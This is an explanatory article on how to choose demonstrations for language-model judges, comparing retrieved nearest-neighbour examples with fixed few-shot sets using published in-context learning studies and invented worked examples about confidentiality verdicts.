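# Retrieved nearest-neighbour examples versus fixed few-shot examples for language-model judges

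## What is a language-model judge, and how are its examples chosen?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score, label or compare outputs, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges to evaluate chatbots, filter training data and provide feedback for training new models. Human annotators did this work first and still do some of it, but they are slow and expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

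A judge's prompt often contains demonstrations, which are past cases shown with their labels and sometimes with rationales that explain those labels. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. A developer can give the judge a fixed set of demonstrations for every case, or use software to retrieve a set of stored cases that most resemble each new one. The two methods can produce different labels for the same case, which matters most when the labels are used to train another model.

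### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where *x* is the case, *C* is the context around it, ⊕ is the way the two are joined, and the evaluation is whatever the model then generates. Demonstrations belong to *C*. So do the instructions and any principles or rubric, a rubric being a list of criteria for the task. None of these parts is compulsory. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench that has no demonstrations at all: it lists qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, warns against favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, the judge compares two answers in the light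 of a principle drawn at random from a written list.

A language-model judge may evaluate a single response, a pair of responses or a longer list, formats that *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise. The judge may output a score (commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10), a label such as yes or no, or a preference for one response over another.

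### From labels to a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a model, called the policy, so that outputs with high reward become more likely. Lambert gives the core of the update as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the model's weights θ to make an output more probable, and Ψ measures how good that output was. The update makes the output more probable if Ψ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm computes Ψ from a set of scores or labels called the reward signal. When a judge rather than people supplies them, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing the probability that a human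 prefers one response to another with the probability that a judge does. The demonstrations in the judge's prompt affect the judge's probability, and so they affect what the policy learns.

A judge can be used to train a policy in two ways, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried both in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In the first, they showed the judge two responses and used the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2" as a soft preference, such as 0.6 to 0.4. Because judges tend to favour one position, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict these preferences and used it to score the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning. With this method, the judge's demonstrations are used only before reinforcement learning starts.

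The second route drops the reward model. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 while training runs, and the score is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If a judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, its score is 7.5, which the researchers rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The judge's prompt, including its demonstrations, affects every reward. Using the judge's score as the reward is attractive because a reward model, which learns from the initial policy's outputs, becomes outdated as training moves the policy away from them.

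Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on judge labels by the first route over those from a baseline trained without a reward 71% of the time. A policy trained on human preferences was preferred over the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Judge labels can therefore replace human labels on some tasks, though their errors add noise or a consistent bias to training.

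### How nearest-neighbour selection works

The usual way to retrieve examples for a judge is k-nearest-neighbour selection. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced this method for prompts as KATE in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* and tested it on sentiment classification, question answering and describing tables.

1. Build an example pool, a stored set of labelled cases. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, a guide to a commercial evaluation tool, describes one source: when a reviewer overrules the judge, the tool stores the corrected score and the reviewer's explanation for use as a demonstration.
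2. Embed every case in the pool. An encoder, which is a model separate from the judge, turns each text into an embedding, a vector that represents it, so that similar texts lie close together. The developer can do this once, in advance.
3. Embed the new case with the same encoder.
4. Compute the similarity between the new case's vector and every vector in the pool.
5. Take the *k* cases with the highest similarity.
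6. Put them in order.
7. Insert them, with their labels, into the prompt ahead of the new case, and run the judge.

The most common measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v* it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of components or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

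The order in step 6 seems to matter little. On one set of factual questions, Liu and colleagues scored 41.6 with the nearest example first and 42.8 with it last, next to the new question. On two other sets, putting the nearest example first scored slightly higher.

Each case a judge scores has two parts, the user's prompt and the response, so the developer must choose whether to embed the prompt, the response, or both, a choice that plain classification doesn't raise. The embedded text is called the retrieval key. If the key is the prompt alone, the judge sees the same examples when it scores two responses to the same prompt. If the key includes the response, the judge may score the two responses against different examples.

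### A worked example

Suppose a judge has to decide whether an assistant's advice respects a friend's confidence. A user writes that her friend Dana has told her in secret about job interviews elsewhere, and that their manager, who is planning next year's staffing, has asked whether anyone might leave. The assistant advises her not to mention any interviews but to suggest that the manager find a backup for Dana's projects. The pool of possible examples for the judge holds six labelled cases. Each case's prompt and response are compared together with those of the new case, and the similarity scores are invented for illustration.

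| Case | Situation | Assistant's advice | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A friend secretly plans to resign; a colleague asks about it | Decline to answer | Respects | 0.88 |
| B | A friend is pregnant and has told nobody at work; the team lead asks about her absences | Hint at happy news | Breaches | 0.81 |
| C | A friend is seriously ill; his sister asks how he is | Name the illness so that she can help | Breaches | 0.63 |
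| D | A friend is in debt; the user's partner asks why he cancelled a trip | Say that he had his own reasons | Respects | 0.58 |
| E | A friend is secretly engaged; the user is writing a birthday toast | Leave the engagement out | Respects | 0.44 |
| F | A friend admitted to cheating in an exam; the user wants a story for a party | Tell it without his name | Breaches | 0.37 |

With *k* = 2, the software takes A and B. A developer who prefers a fixed set might have chosen C and D months earlier, one for each label.

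| Part of the prompt | Fixed set | Retrieved set |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Decide whether the advice respects the friend's confidence | The same |
| Principle | Advice should not reveal, directly or by hints, what a friend said in confidence | The same |
| First demonstration | C, the illness: breaches | B, the pregnancy: breaches |
| Second demonstration | D, the debt: respects | A, the resignation: respects |
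| Case to judge | Dana's interviews | The same |

If the next case is about a friend's illness, only the last row of the left column will change, while the right column will probably also include case C.

The example also shows that the most similar case is not always the most useful. Case A ranks above Case B because it is about leaving a job, but its label is wrong for Dana's case and can mislead the judge. Case B is useful because it depends on a hint, as Dana's case does. The ranking also depends on the encoder. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 to classify film reviews, accuracy was 93.43% with examples retrieved by an encoder trained on sentiment, and 90.20% with one trained on general sentence similarity.

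### The conditions that studies compare

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a test of judges by the evaluation-software maker Ragas, compared fixed examples, random examples, retrieved examples and a prompt optimised by a coding agent. Other studies compare different methods under similar names, so it helps to distinguish five conditions.

- No examples: the judge has only its instructions and any rubric. This is a serious competitor, since Lee and colleagues found that demonstrations helped on only some of their tasks.
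- A random fixed set: the developer draws demonstrations once and keeps them for every case. The draw may be balanced by label, as in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), where the graders' prompts held five positive and five negative examples picked at random from the training data.
- A curated or optimised fixed set: a person or an algorithm picks the demonstrations for quality. Lee and colleagues chose theirs by hand to cover a range of topics. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) sorts human-rated stories into clusters by their scores and selects representative ones. The GUIDE method, in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026), looks for examples that mark the boundary between adjacent grades.
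- Random examples redrawn per case: each case gets its own random draw from the pool.
- A retrieved set: each case gets its nearest neighbours.

Many claims for retrieval rest on its beating random examples, often redrawn for each case. This does not show that retrieval beats a good fixed set. Let *a*(*S*, *x*) be the probability that the judge labels case *x* correctly when its prompt contains the example set *S*. If the examples are redrawn at random for each case, the judge's expected accuracy is the average of *a* over all cases and all possible sets, which is also the average accuracy of all random fixed sets. Redrawn examples therefore perform like a typical fixed set, but a developer with some held-out labelled cases can try twenty sets and keep the best.

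Some sets of examples can do much better than the average set. Liu and colleagues drew random examples for GPT-3 five times on a sentiment task and got accuracies of 94.6, 95.0, 95.8, 93.9 and 86.9, a mean of 93.2. A retrieval method that scored 94.5 on this task would be above the mean but below three of the five draws. In grading, GUIDE reduced the rate of confusion between adjacent scores on one dataset from 0.26 with a naive baseline to 0.08.

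Studies do not always make clear which random condition they ran. For the film reviews, Liu and colleagues describe a fresh draw for each test sentence and report 87.95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.74 points over five runs, against 91.99% for retrieval with a general-purpose encoder. With independent draws for 25,000 reviews, accuracy should vary by only about 0.2 points from run to run, so each run probably reused one set throughout. In either case, the baseline examples were not curated, and a well-chosen fixed set might match retrieval's lead of about 4 points, or one and a half standard deviations.

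### Measures of agreement

Four measures recur in this research. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the judge's label matches the reference label, usually a human one. Precision, *P*, is the share of the judge's "breaches" labels that are right, and recall, *R*, is the share of real breaches that the judge labels "breaches"; F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, so a judge that labels every case "respects" scores 0 however common that label is. Quadratic weighted kappa adapts this to ordered grades by weighting each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. If the human gave a 1, a judge's 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 2.

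Studies of grading tend to report several of these measures together, as *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) does with accuracy and both kappas. Accuracy alone counts a near miss the same as a large error. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), the best of four models matched the human grade only 28% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether its other grades were one step off or four. The reference labels are also imperfect. The averaged human ratings behind the story judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had an intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency among raters, of 0.60, which its authors call moderately reliable.

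## What has research on in-context learning found about nearest-neighbour examples?

Most research on nearest-neighbour examples concerns tasks other than judging, such as answering factual questions or sorting customers' messages. The first studies found that retrieved examples gave much better results than random ones. Later studies showed that carefully chosen fixed examples also bring large gains, and that the choice of examples matters less when the prompt contains hundreds of them.

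### The first experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With each question, they showed it either the ten most similar questions in the pool or the ten least similar, along with the answers. GPT-3 got 46% right with the nearest examples and 31% with the farthest. The researchers then compared retrieved examples with random ones on five datasets. Their encoder was RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose language model, used both as released and after further training on a related task.

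| Task | Examples per prompt | Random | Retrieved, encoder as released | Retrieved, best further-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Describing tables | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the tables, where they measure word overlap with a human description. Natural Questions and the tables gained most, by 13.0 and 11.9 points. (The paper's abstract reports these as relative gains of 45.5% and 41.9% over the random baseline.) On both tasks, a similar example can supply facts or a format that the model needs. For a table of a college basketball player's averages, the software found descriptions of two other players, and GPT-3 followed their pattern of points, rebounds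 and assists. With random examples, it left out the rebounds and assists and invented a university. However, on TriviaQA, the encoder as released found examples that were worse than random ones.

Classifying film reviews is the task most like judging, since the model reads a text and picks one of two labels. With random examples, GPT-3 misclassified 12% of reviews. Retrieval improved accuracy by 4 points, which removed a third of those errors.

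It is less clear why retrieval helped there. Liu and colleagues also took a majority vote of the neighbours' labels without using GPT-3. With the encoder as released, the vote was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. The neighbours' labels were therefore almost no help in predicting the new review's label, so GPT-3 must have gained something else from the examples, unless the 4 points were partly luck. With an encoder trained on sentiment, the vote alone reached 92.5%, one point below GPT-3 with the same neighbours. Such a vote takes very little compute, and a judge with retrieved examples ought to beat it.

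On Natural Questions, results with retrieved examples also improved steadily as the pool grew from 1,000 cases to 70,000, while results with randomly selected examples barely changed. A judge's pool may well be at the small end of this range or below it, because people have to label each case.

### Retrievers trained on the model's own probabilities

The most similar example is not always the most useful, so in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) trained a retriever to find helpful examples directly. Their task was semantic parsing, in which a model turns a request such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal command.

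1. Take a training case with input *x* and correct output *y*. Use BM25, a search method based on shared words, to find 50 other cases whose outputs resemble *y*.
2. Put each candidate example *e* in a prompt by itself, followed by *x*, and have a language model compute the probability of the correct output:

$$s(e) = P(y \mid e, x)$$

3. Mark the five candidates with the highest scores as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.
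4. Train two encoders, one for new cases and one for examples, so that the vector of a case lies close to its positive examples and far from its negative ones.

The last step is called contrastive learning. If sim(*x*, *e*) is the inner product of the two vectors, training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,e^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,e^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,e^-_j)}}$$

where *e*⁺ is a positive example and the *e*⁻ are negative ones, together with examples that belong to other cases in the same training batch. The loss is small when the case is much more similar to its helpful example than to the rest. Once training is over, the software needs no correct output: it embeds the new case and looks up the nearest examples as before.

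The right label for Dana's job interviews is "breaches". The judge might give that label a probability of 0.7 after seeing the pregnancy example and 0.4 after seeing the resignation example. The pregnancy example would then count as positive and the resignation example as negative, although the resignation is more similar to Dana's case. From many such comparisons, the retriever could learn that hints matter more than the subject of the secret.

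On MTOP, a set of spoken-assistant commands, the language model GPT-Neo produced the exact command 7.3% of the time with random examples, 48.7% with neighbours from a sentence encoder, 52.9% with BM25 and 64.2% with the trained retriever. These gains are far larger than any in the first experiments, but the task explains much of the difference. The model has to write in a notation it may never have seen, so it needs examples with the right pieces of notation, whereas a judge only has to write "breaches" or a number from 1 to 10.

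Rubin and colleagues scored each candidate alone, although the final prompt contains many examples that may repeat or contradict one another. Their trained retriever also missed some helpful examples, since accuracy on MTOP was 71.6% when they ranked candidates at test time by the true score *s*(*e*), which requires knowing the answer.

A survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), lists several successors, including UPRISE and Dr.ICL, which also use contrastive learning, and RetICL, which uses reinforcement learning to pick examples one after another. Rubin and colleagues found that a retriever trained on GPT-Neo's scores also helped larger models such as GPT-3. However, *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) lists heavy computation and retraining for each new task or model as the main drawbacks of trained retrievers,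 so a developer who changes the judge model may have to train the retriever again.

Simpler training can also work. In *Meta-Sel*, Wang and Jia (2026) predict whether a stored example has the same label as the new case from two features, their similarity in wording and the ratio of their lengths. They tested this on intent classification, where a system sorts users' messages by what the user wants. The predictor never calls a language model, and anyone can read its two weights. It assumes that an example with the same label is helpful, but the coin-toss vote on film reviews gives some reason to doubt this.

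### What a careful choice of fixed examples can do

All the comparisons so far are between retrieved and random examples. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) measured how much fixed sets differ in accuracy. Chang and Jia drew 50 random prompts of four examples each for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tested every prompt on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Average accuracy was 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and the worst prompt scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing. On a news-sorting task, the average was 83.5% and the worst prompt scored 70.4%.

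Chang and Jia then looked for examples that work well regardless of which other examples are in the prompt. They built tens of thousands of random prompts, ran each one on a small labelled test set, and scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it. They kept the 20 examples with the highest scores and built new prompts from those. On the film-review sentences, average accuracy rose to 86.7%, and the worst prompt scored 68.2%. Over five tasks and two models, this method raised average accuracy by 7.7 points. A second method, which fits a linear model to the effect of each example at each position in the prompt, raised it by 6.3 points.

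Curated examples can still produce a poor prompt. On one task, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, the worst prompt drawn from them scored 50.2%. A developer should therefore test the exact set that will go into the judge's prompt, rather than trust examples that did well in other combinations. Chang and Jia estimate that the method needs results from at least 10,000 prompts. The best examples also depend on the model. For film reviews, examples' scores with GPT-J had a correlation of only 0.15 with their scores with the larger OPT-13B, though the correlation between two OPT models was 0.76.

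One of Chang and Jia's tests resembles the film-review experiment of Liu and colleagues, although Chang and Jia did not compare their curated sets with retrieval. Both studies took examples from the same collection of short review sentences and tested them on longer reviews from another collection. GPT-J averaged 86.5% with random fixed sets and 91.6% with sets curated by the second method, a gain of 5.1 points. Retrieval raised GPT-3's score by 4 to 5.5 points with the same two encoders as in the voting test. Curation seems to have helped about as much as retrieval, though the comparison is rough because the models and test samples differ.

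Researchers can also choose good examples before anyone labels them. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Su, Kasai and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called vote-*k* for deciding which cases people should label. Each unlabelled case votes for its 150 nearest neighbours, and the case with the most votes joins the set to be labelled. A vote counts as 1 at first, a tenth once one of the voter's neighbours is in the set, and a hundredth once two are, which spreads out the choices. Voting selects a tenth of the set. The rest are chosen to cover a range of model confidence, excluding the cases with the highest confidence.

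With 18 labelled cases, vote-*k* gives a fixed set, because all of them fit in the prompt. Averaged over ten tasks, this set scored 5.8 points higher than 18 random cases. With less than a fifth of the labels, it also beat retrieval from a pool of 100 random cases on six of the ten tasks, including four of the five classification tasks. Few other studies compare a well-chosen fixed set with retrieved neighbours.

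Retrieval did better with a better pool. When Su and colleagues retrieved examples for each test case from 100 cases chosen by vote-*k*, GPT-J scored higher than with the 18 fixed examples on all five classification tasks, by 1.2 to 6.5 points. Some of that gain may come from having more labelled cases. Still, the results gave developers with 100 well-chosen cases and room for only a few in the prompt a reason to use retrieval, at least with GPT-J. On some of these tasks, GPT-J was barely better than guessing.

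The two studies differ on what makes a good set of examples. Su and colleagues looked for diverse examples, while the best examples that Chang and Jia found were no more diverse than random ones. Chang and Jia suggest that diversity matters more when software finds a neighbour for each new case than when the same set is used for every case. The best collection of labelled cases could therefore depend on which method a team plans to use.

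### Does the advantage last in long prompts?

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time, so these early studies had to choose a handful of examples, or a few dozen short ones. Later models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared BM25 retrieval with random fixed sets as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Retrieval helped most on Banking-77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible labels, where its lead fell from 51.5 points with one example in the prompt to 4.9 points with 1,500.

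The large number of labels explains much of the early lead. A single random example shows the model only one of the 77 labels, while a similarly worded message often has the correct one. With 1,500 examples, each label appears about 19 times on average, regardless of how the examples are selected.

Even so, retrieval did slightly better on all five classification tasks with Qwen 2.5, one of the newer models in the study. Its best result was 0.9 to 4.6 points above the best result with random sets. Each test used only 250 cases, so the smallest difference is about two cases. On a summarisation task, retrieval did very slightly worse.

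*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found even less difference. It compared several selection methods with a single random set of 64 examples, used for every case, on 18 datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. Retrieved neighbours were significantly better than the random set in 5 of 54 tests, when chance alone would produce one to three. The lack of a significant difference in the other tests does not prove that the methods are equal, and three of the five successes were among the 15 classification tests. But another method was significantly better than the random set in six of those 15. It grouped the pool into clusters and took the example nearest the centre of each, which gives a diverse set that does not depend on the case.

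The study suggests that selection matters so little because 64 examples already covered over 80% of the whole dataset's volume in embedding space on almost every task, leaving little for better selection to add. With fewer examples, retrieval had a clear advantage.

### Results from newer models

In most results from 2025 and 2026, the lead of retrieved examples over random ones shrinks as more examples are added, though this depends on the task. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples. On three datasets, covering logical inference, maths and the choice of software tools, random examples came close to matching retrieved ones as the number grew. On the fourth, which has 50 types of question, performance with retrieved examples stopped improving after about 50 examples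 but was still ahead at 200. A prompt that combined 20 retrieved examples with a larger fixed set did at least as well as the best single method.

Smaller models still seem to benefit from careful selection of examples. Wang and Jia compared 12 selection methods on four sets of users' messages, using five open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Selecting by similarity alone was a strong baseline, and the best method varied with the dataset and model. More elaborate methods helped the smallest models most and sometimes made larger ones perform worse when there were many fine-grained labels.

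Stronger models may need examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested worked solutions to reasoning problems and found that, for capable models such as Qwen 2.5, they mainly showed the model how to lay out its answer. After the researchers corrected for differences in layout, these models did best with no examples. Examples can still give a judge information it lacks, however. A capable model can already do arithmetic, but it has no way to determine where a particular developer draws the line between a harmless remark and a breach of confidence unless the prompt shows it.

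In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence against choosing examples by similarity. For each test question, they gave the model either the most similar or the least similar examples from the pool, and they averaged the results over five models, from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3. The most similar examples worked better on Banking-77. But on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, where each example included a written chain of reasoning, the most similar examples did consistently worse than the least similar ones or those chosen without retrieval.

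Chung and colleagues argue that problems that look alike can need different methods, so a similar example may show the model the wrong steps. They also shuffled the same set of examples five times and found that the spread in accuracy across orderings grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks but stayed low on classification. The earlier finding that order hardly matters may therefore not hold for examples with long explanations.

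### How far do these findings apply to judges?

Judging ends in a label, like classification, but the judge may need to reason first, and its demonstrations often contain rationales. The problem found on reasoning tasks could therefore also affect judges of this kind. In Dana's case, a rationale about declining to answer, retrieved with the resignation example, could lead the judge to overlook the hint. However, Chung and colleagues matched only the questions, and a retrieval key that includes the response might find more suitable rationales.

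Judges usually have few labels to choose from, which favours fixed sets. Much of retrieval's early lead on Banking-77 came from finding the right label among 77, but a judge usually chooses among two to ten, so a fixed set can include several examples of each label.

Longer examples have the opposite effect. An average example from Banking-77 is 27 tokens long, so 1,500 of them take up about 41,000 tokens. A worked geometry problem is about 30 times as long, and a demonstration with a prompt, a response and a rationale could easily match that. Only 50 examples of that length would fit in the same space. Many judges use far fewer, because long prompts cost money, and retrieval has its largest advantage when examples are few. That advantage is not certain with long inputs. *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) tested an adapted version of Llama 2 on questions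 about long documents. The nearest example gave slightly worse results than a random one on both question sets, perhaps because the model copied the example's answer.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested a task closer to judging than any of these. A Mistral model had to decide whether a text was an illicit promotion, a yes-or-no label like those content moderators assign. Retrieved examples beat random ones at almost every number of examples, whether the software matched words or embeddings. This suggests that retrieval can help a model apply a rule about content, though the study did not compare retrieval with a curated fixed set.

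The largest difference is in what counts as a right answer. A customer message reporting a stolen card has a clear label, and similar messages nearly always share it. Judges often face boundary pairs, which are two very similar cases with different labels, and sometimes the labels differ only because different people assigned them. Whatever the reason for the difference, a retriever trained by the method of Rubin and colleagues would treat the recorded label as correct. It would favour examples that push the judge towards that label, even where another reviewer would have chosen the opposite one.

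## Why can a similar example mislead a judge?

A judge that repeats the nearest neighbour's label will be right only if the new case deserves the same label. A single detail can change the correct label, and the more similar the cases are otherwise, the more likely the judge is to make this mistake. How often it does so depends on what it learns from its demonstrations.

### What a demonstration supplies

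In case B of the earlier example, the assistant hints at a friend's pregnancy and the label is "breaches". This demonstration can give a judge four things:

- the format: the answer is a single word;
- the range of labels: "breaches" is one of the permitted answers;
- the location of the threshold: a hint is enough to count as a breach;
- a label to copy: "breaches" followed a text much like the new one.

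Almost any example shows the judge the format and some of the range. An example also gives the judge a threshold and a label to copy, but these are useful only if the example's label is right. Researchers disagree about how much correct labels matter.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels on the examples in prompts with random ones. They tested six models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 randomly chosen examples. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Scores fell further when the example texts came from an unrelated source (3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups) or when random English words replaced the real labels (5 to 16 points with the usual way of prompting). The researchers concluded that examples mainly show a model the format, the kind of text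 and the set of possible labels.

Random labels are a mild test, however, because half of them are right when there are two options. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) instead flipped every label, so that positive reviews in the prompt were marked negative and negative ones positive. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A score so far below chance means the model followed the examples against the ordinary meaning of the words. The accuracy of GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions, fell only to about chance.

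Labels also matter in newer small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight tasks. The model averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were flipped. On the two sentiment tasks, flipped labels lowered its score from above 90% to just under 50%, so they cancelled what the model already knew without teaching it the opposite rule.

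A judge usually has a written principle as well as examples, but the principle may not protect it against a bad example. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using political texts and categories defined in a written codebook. For each report in a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, they retrieved the nearest examples. They then swapped two common labels in these examples, "assassination" and "terrorism", but left the definitions correct. Llama 3.3 70B's average F1 across the 12 categories, weighted by frequency, fell from 0.81 to 0.43. With the swapped examples and no codebook, it was 0.40, so the definitions offered little protection.

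### The copying effect

Min and colleagues used random examples. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with nearest neighbours. They gave GPT-J product and restaurant reviews to classify, and random labels lowered its accuracy significantly more when the examples were similar to the review in question.

They then put an exact copy of the review among the examples, labelled either correctly or incorrectly. GPT-J repeated the copy's label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. The larger GPT-NeoX repeated the wrong label 81.7% of the time. With ordinary random examples, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it would have matched a wrong label only about 16% of the time if it had ignored the copy.

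Language models tend to copy the label of an example that closely resembles the input, which researchers called the copying effect. One of their reviews reads "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price", and one of its neighbours reads "This player is not worth any price". The model answered "terrible" when they labelled the neighbour "terrible", and "great" for the same review when they changed the neighbour's label to "great".

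Part of the effect seems to depend on the label's exact wording. The researchers' own method uses no labelled data and attaches random labels to retrieved sentences. They labelled these examples "good" or "bad" but asked the model to answer "great" or "terrible". They also replaced each neighbour with the sentence next to it in its source text. Together, these changes raised GPT-J's average on six datasets from 58.5% to 65.8%.

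Copying a retrieved example's label is often useful, because it gives the right answer whenever similar cases share a label and the pool's labels are correct. But one mislabelled case in the pool can change the verdict on every new case that closely resembles it.

### Misleading by similarity

An example with a rationale can pass on a mistake in reasoning as well as a wrong label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, while trying to avoid writing rationales by hand. They asked a version of GPT-3 to solve 600 arithmetic problems step by step without examples, and it got 128 wrong. They then gave it those 128 problems again, each with eight other problems and its own solutions to them.

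The model still got 25.8% of the 128 problems wrong when given eight randomly chosen problems as examples, and 46.9% wrong when given the eight most similar ones. The researchers called this "misleading by similarity".

One problem asks how long a chef will need to cook the rest of his potatoes after cooking some. The researchers print two of the retrieved examples. Both are also about chefs and potatoes, and in both the model had wrongly given the time for all the potatoes. With the retrieved examples, the model made the same mistake on the new problem. It answered correctly with random examples on other subjects, even though one of those contained an unrelated error.

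Similar examples can mislead a judge because a model's errors tend to cluster among similar problems. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 problems into eight groups by similarity, the model had failed on 52.3% of the problems in the worst group, against 21.3% overall. Eight random examples would therefore contain about 1.7 wrong solutions on average, while eight from the worst group would contain about 4.2. They found that one or two wrong solutions out of eight did little harm.

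This failure depends on the pool containing incorrect rationales. On two other sets of maths problems with human-written solutions, retrieved examples did slightly better than random ones (48.0% against 47.6%, and 39.7% against 36.2%). But correct rationales may not always prevent the failure, since Chung and colleagues found that similar examples did worse on several kinds of reasoning problem.

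Errors in a judge's example pool can easily cluster, because developers may have a language model write the rationales, or one reviewer may have labelled most cases of a certain kind. If that reviewer considered hints harmless and marked them all "respects", retrieval for a new case about a hint will return several of those labels at once, each with a rationale that supports the others. A random or varied set would probably include only one.

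### When one fact decides the label

Both failures can affect judges because embeddings mostly track topic and wording, while a verdict may depend on a single fact. Suppose a judge must decide whether people in short stories acted acceptably. The new case and two stored cases follow.

| | Story | Verdict | Similarity to the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case | While my partner was in the shower, I picked up his phone and read his messages. I had asked him first and he had said no. | Wrong | |
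| Permission given | While my partner was in the shower, I picked up his phone and read his messages. I had asked him first and he had said yes. | Acceptable | 0.97 |
| Flatmate's diary | My flatmate's diary was on the table. She had told me never to open it, but I read a page. | Wrong | 0.31 |

The similarities come from a simple embedding that counts how often each word occurs. In the new case, four words occur twice and 18 occur once, so the squared length of its vector is 4 × 4 + 18 = 34. The permission story differs only in its last word, so the two vectors have an inner product of 33 and a cosine similarity of 33/34, or 0.97. The diary story has the same verdict as the new case, for the same reason, but shares few words with it.

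These two stories about a partner's phone form a boundary pair. A judge that copies the verdict from its nearest neighbour will wrongly call the new case acceptable. If it compared the stories instead, it could learn that the verdict depends on permission, especially if the prompt also contained a story in which the partner refused. GUIDE looks for examples on either side of a boundary for this reason.

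A neural encoder captures more than word counts, but a general-purpose one isn't trained to pick out the fact that decides the verdict. The problem is worse when judging model outputs, because two responses to the same prompt may differ in only one sentence. If the retrieval key joins a long prompt to a short response, that sentence may barely change the vector.

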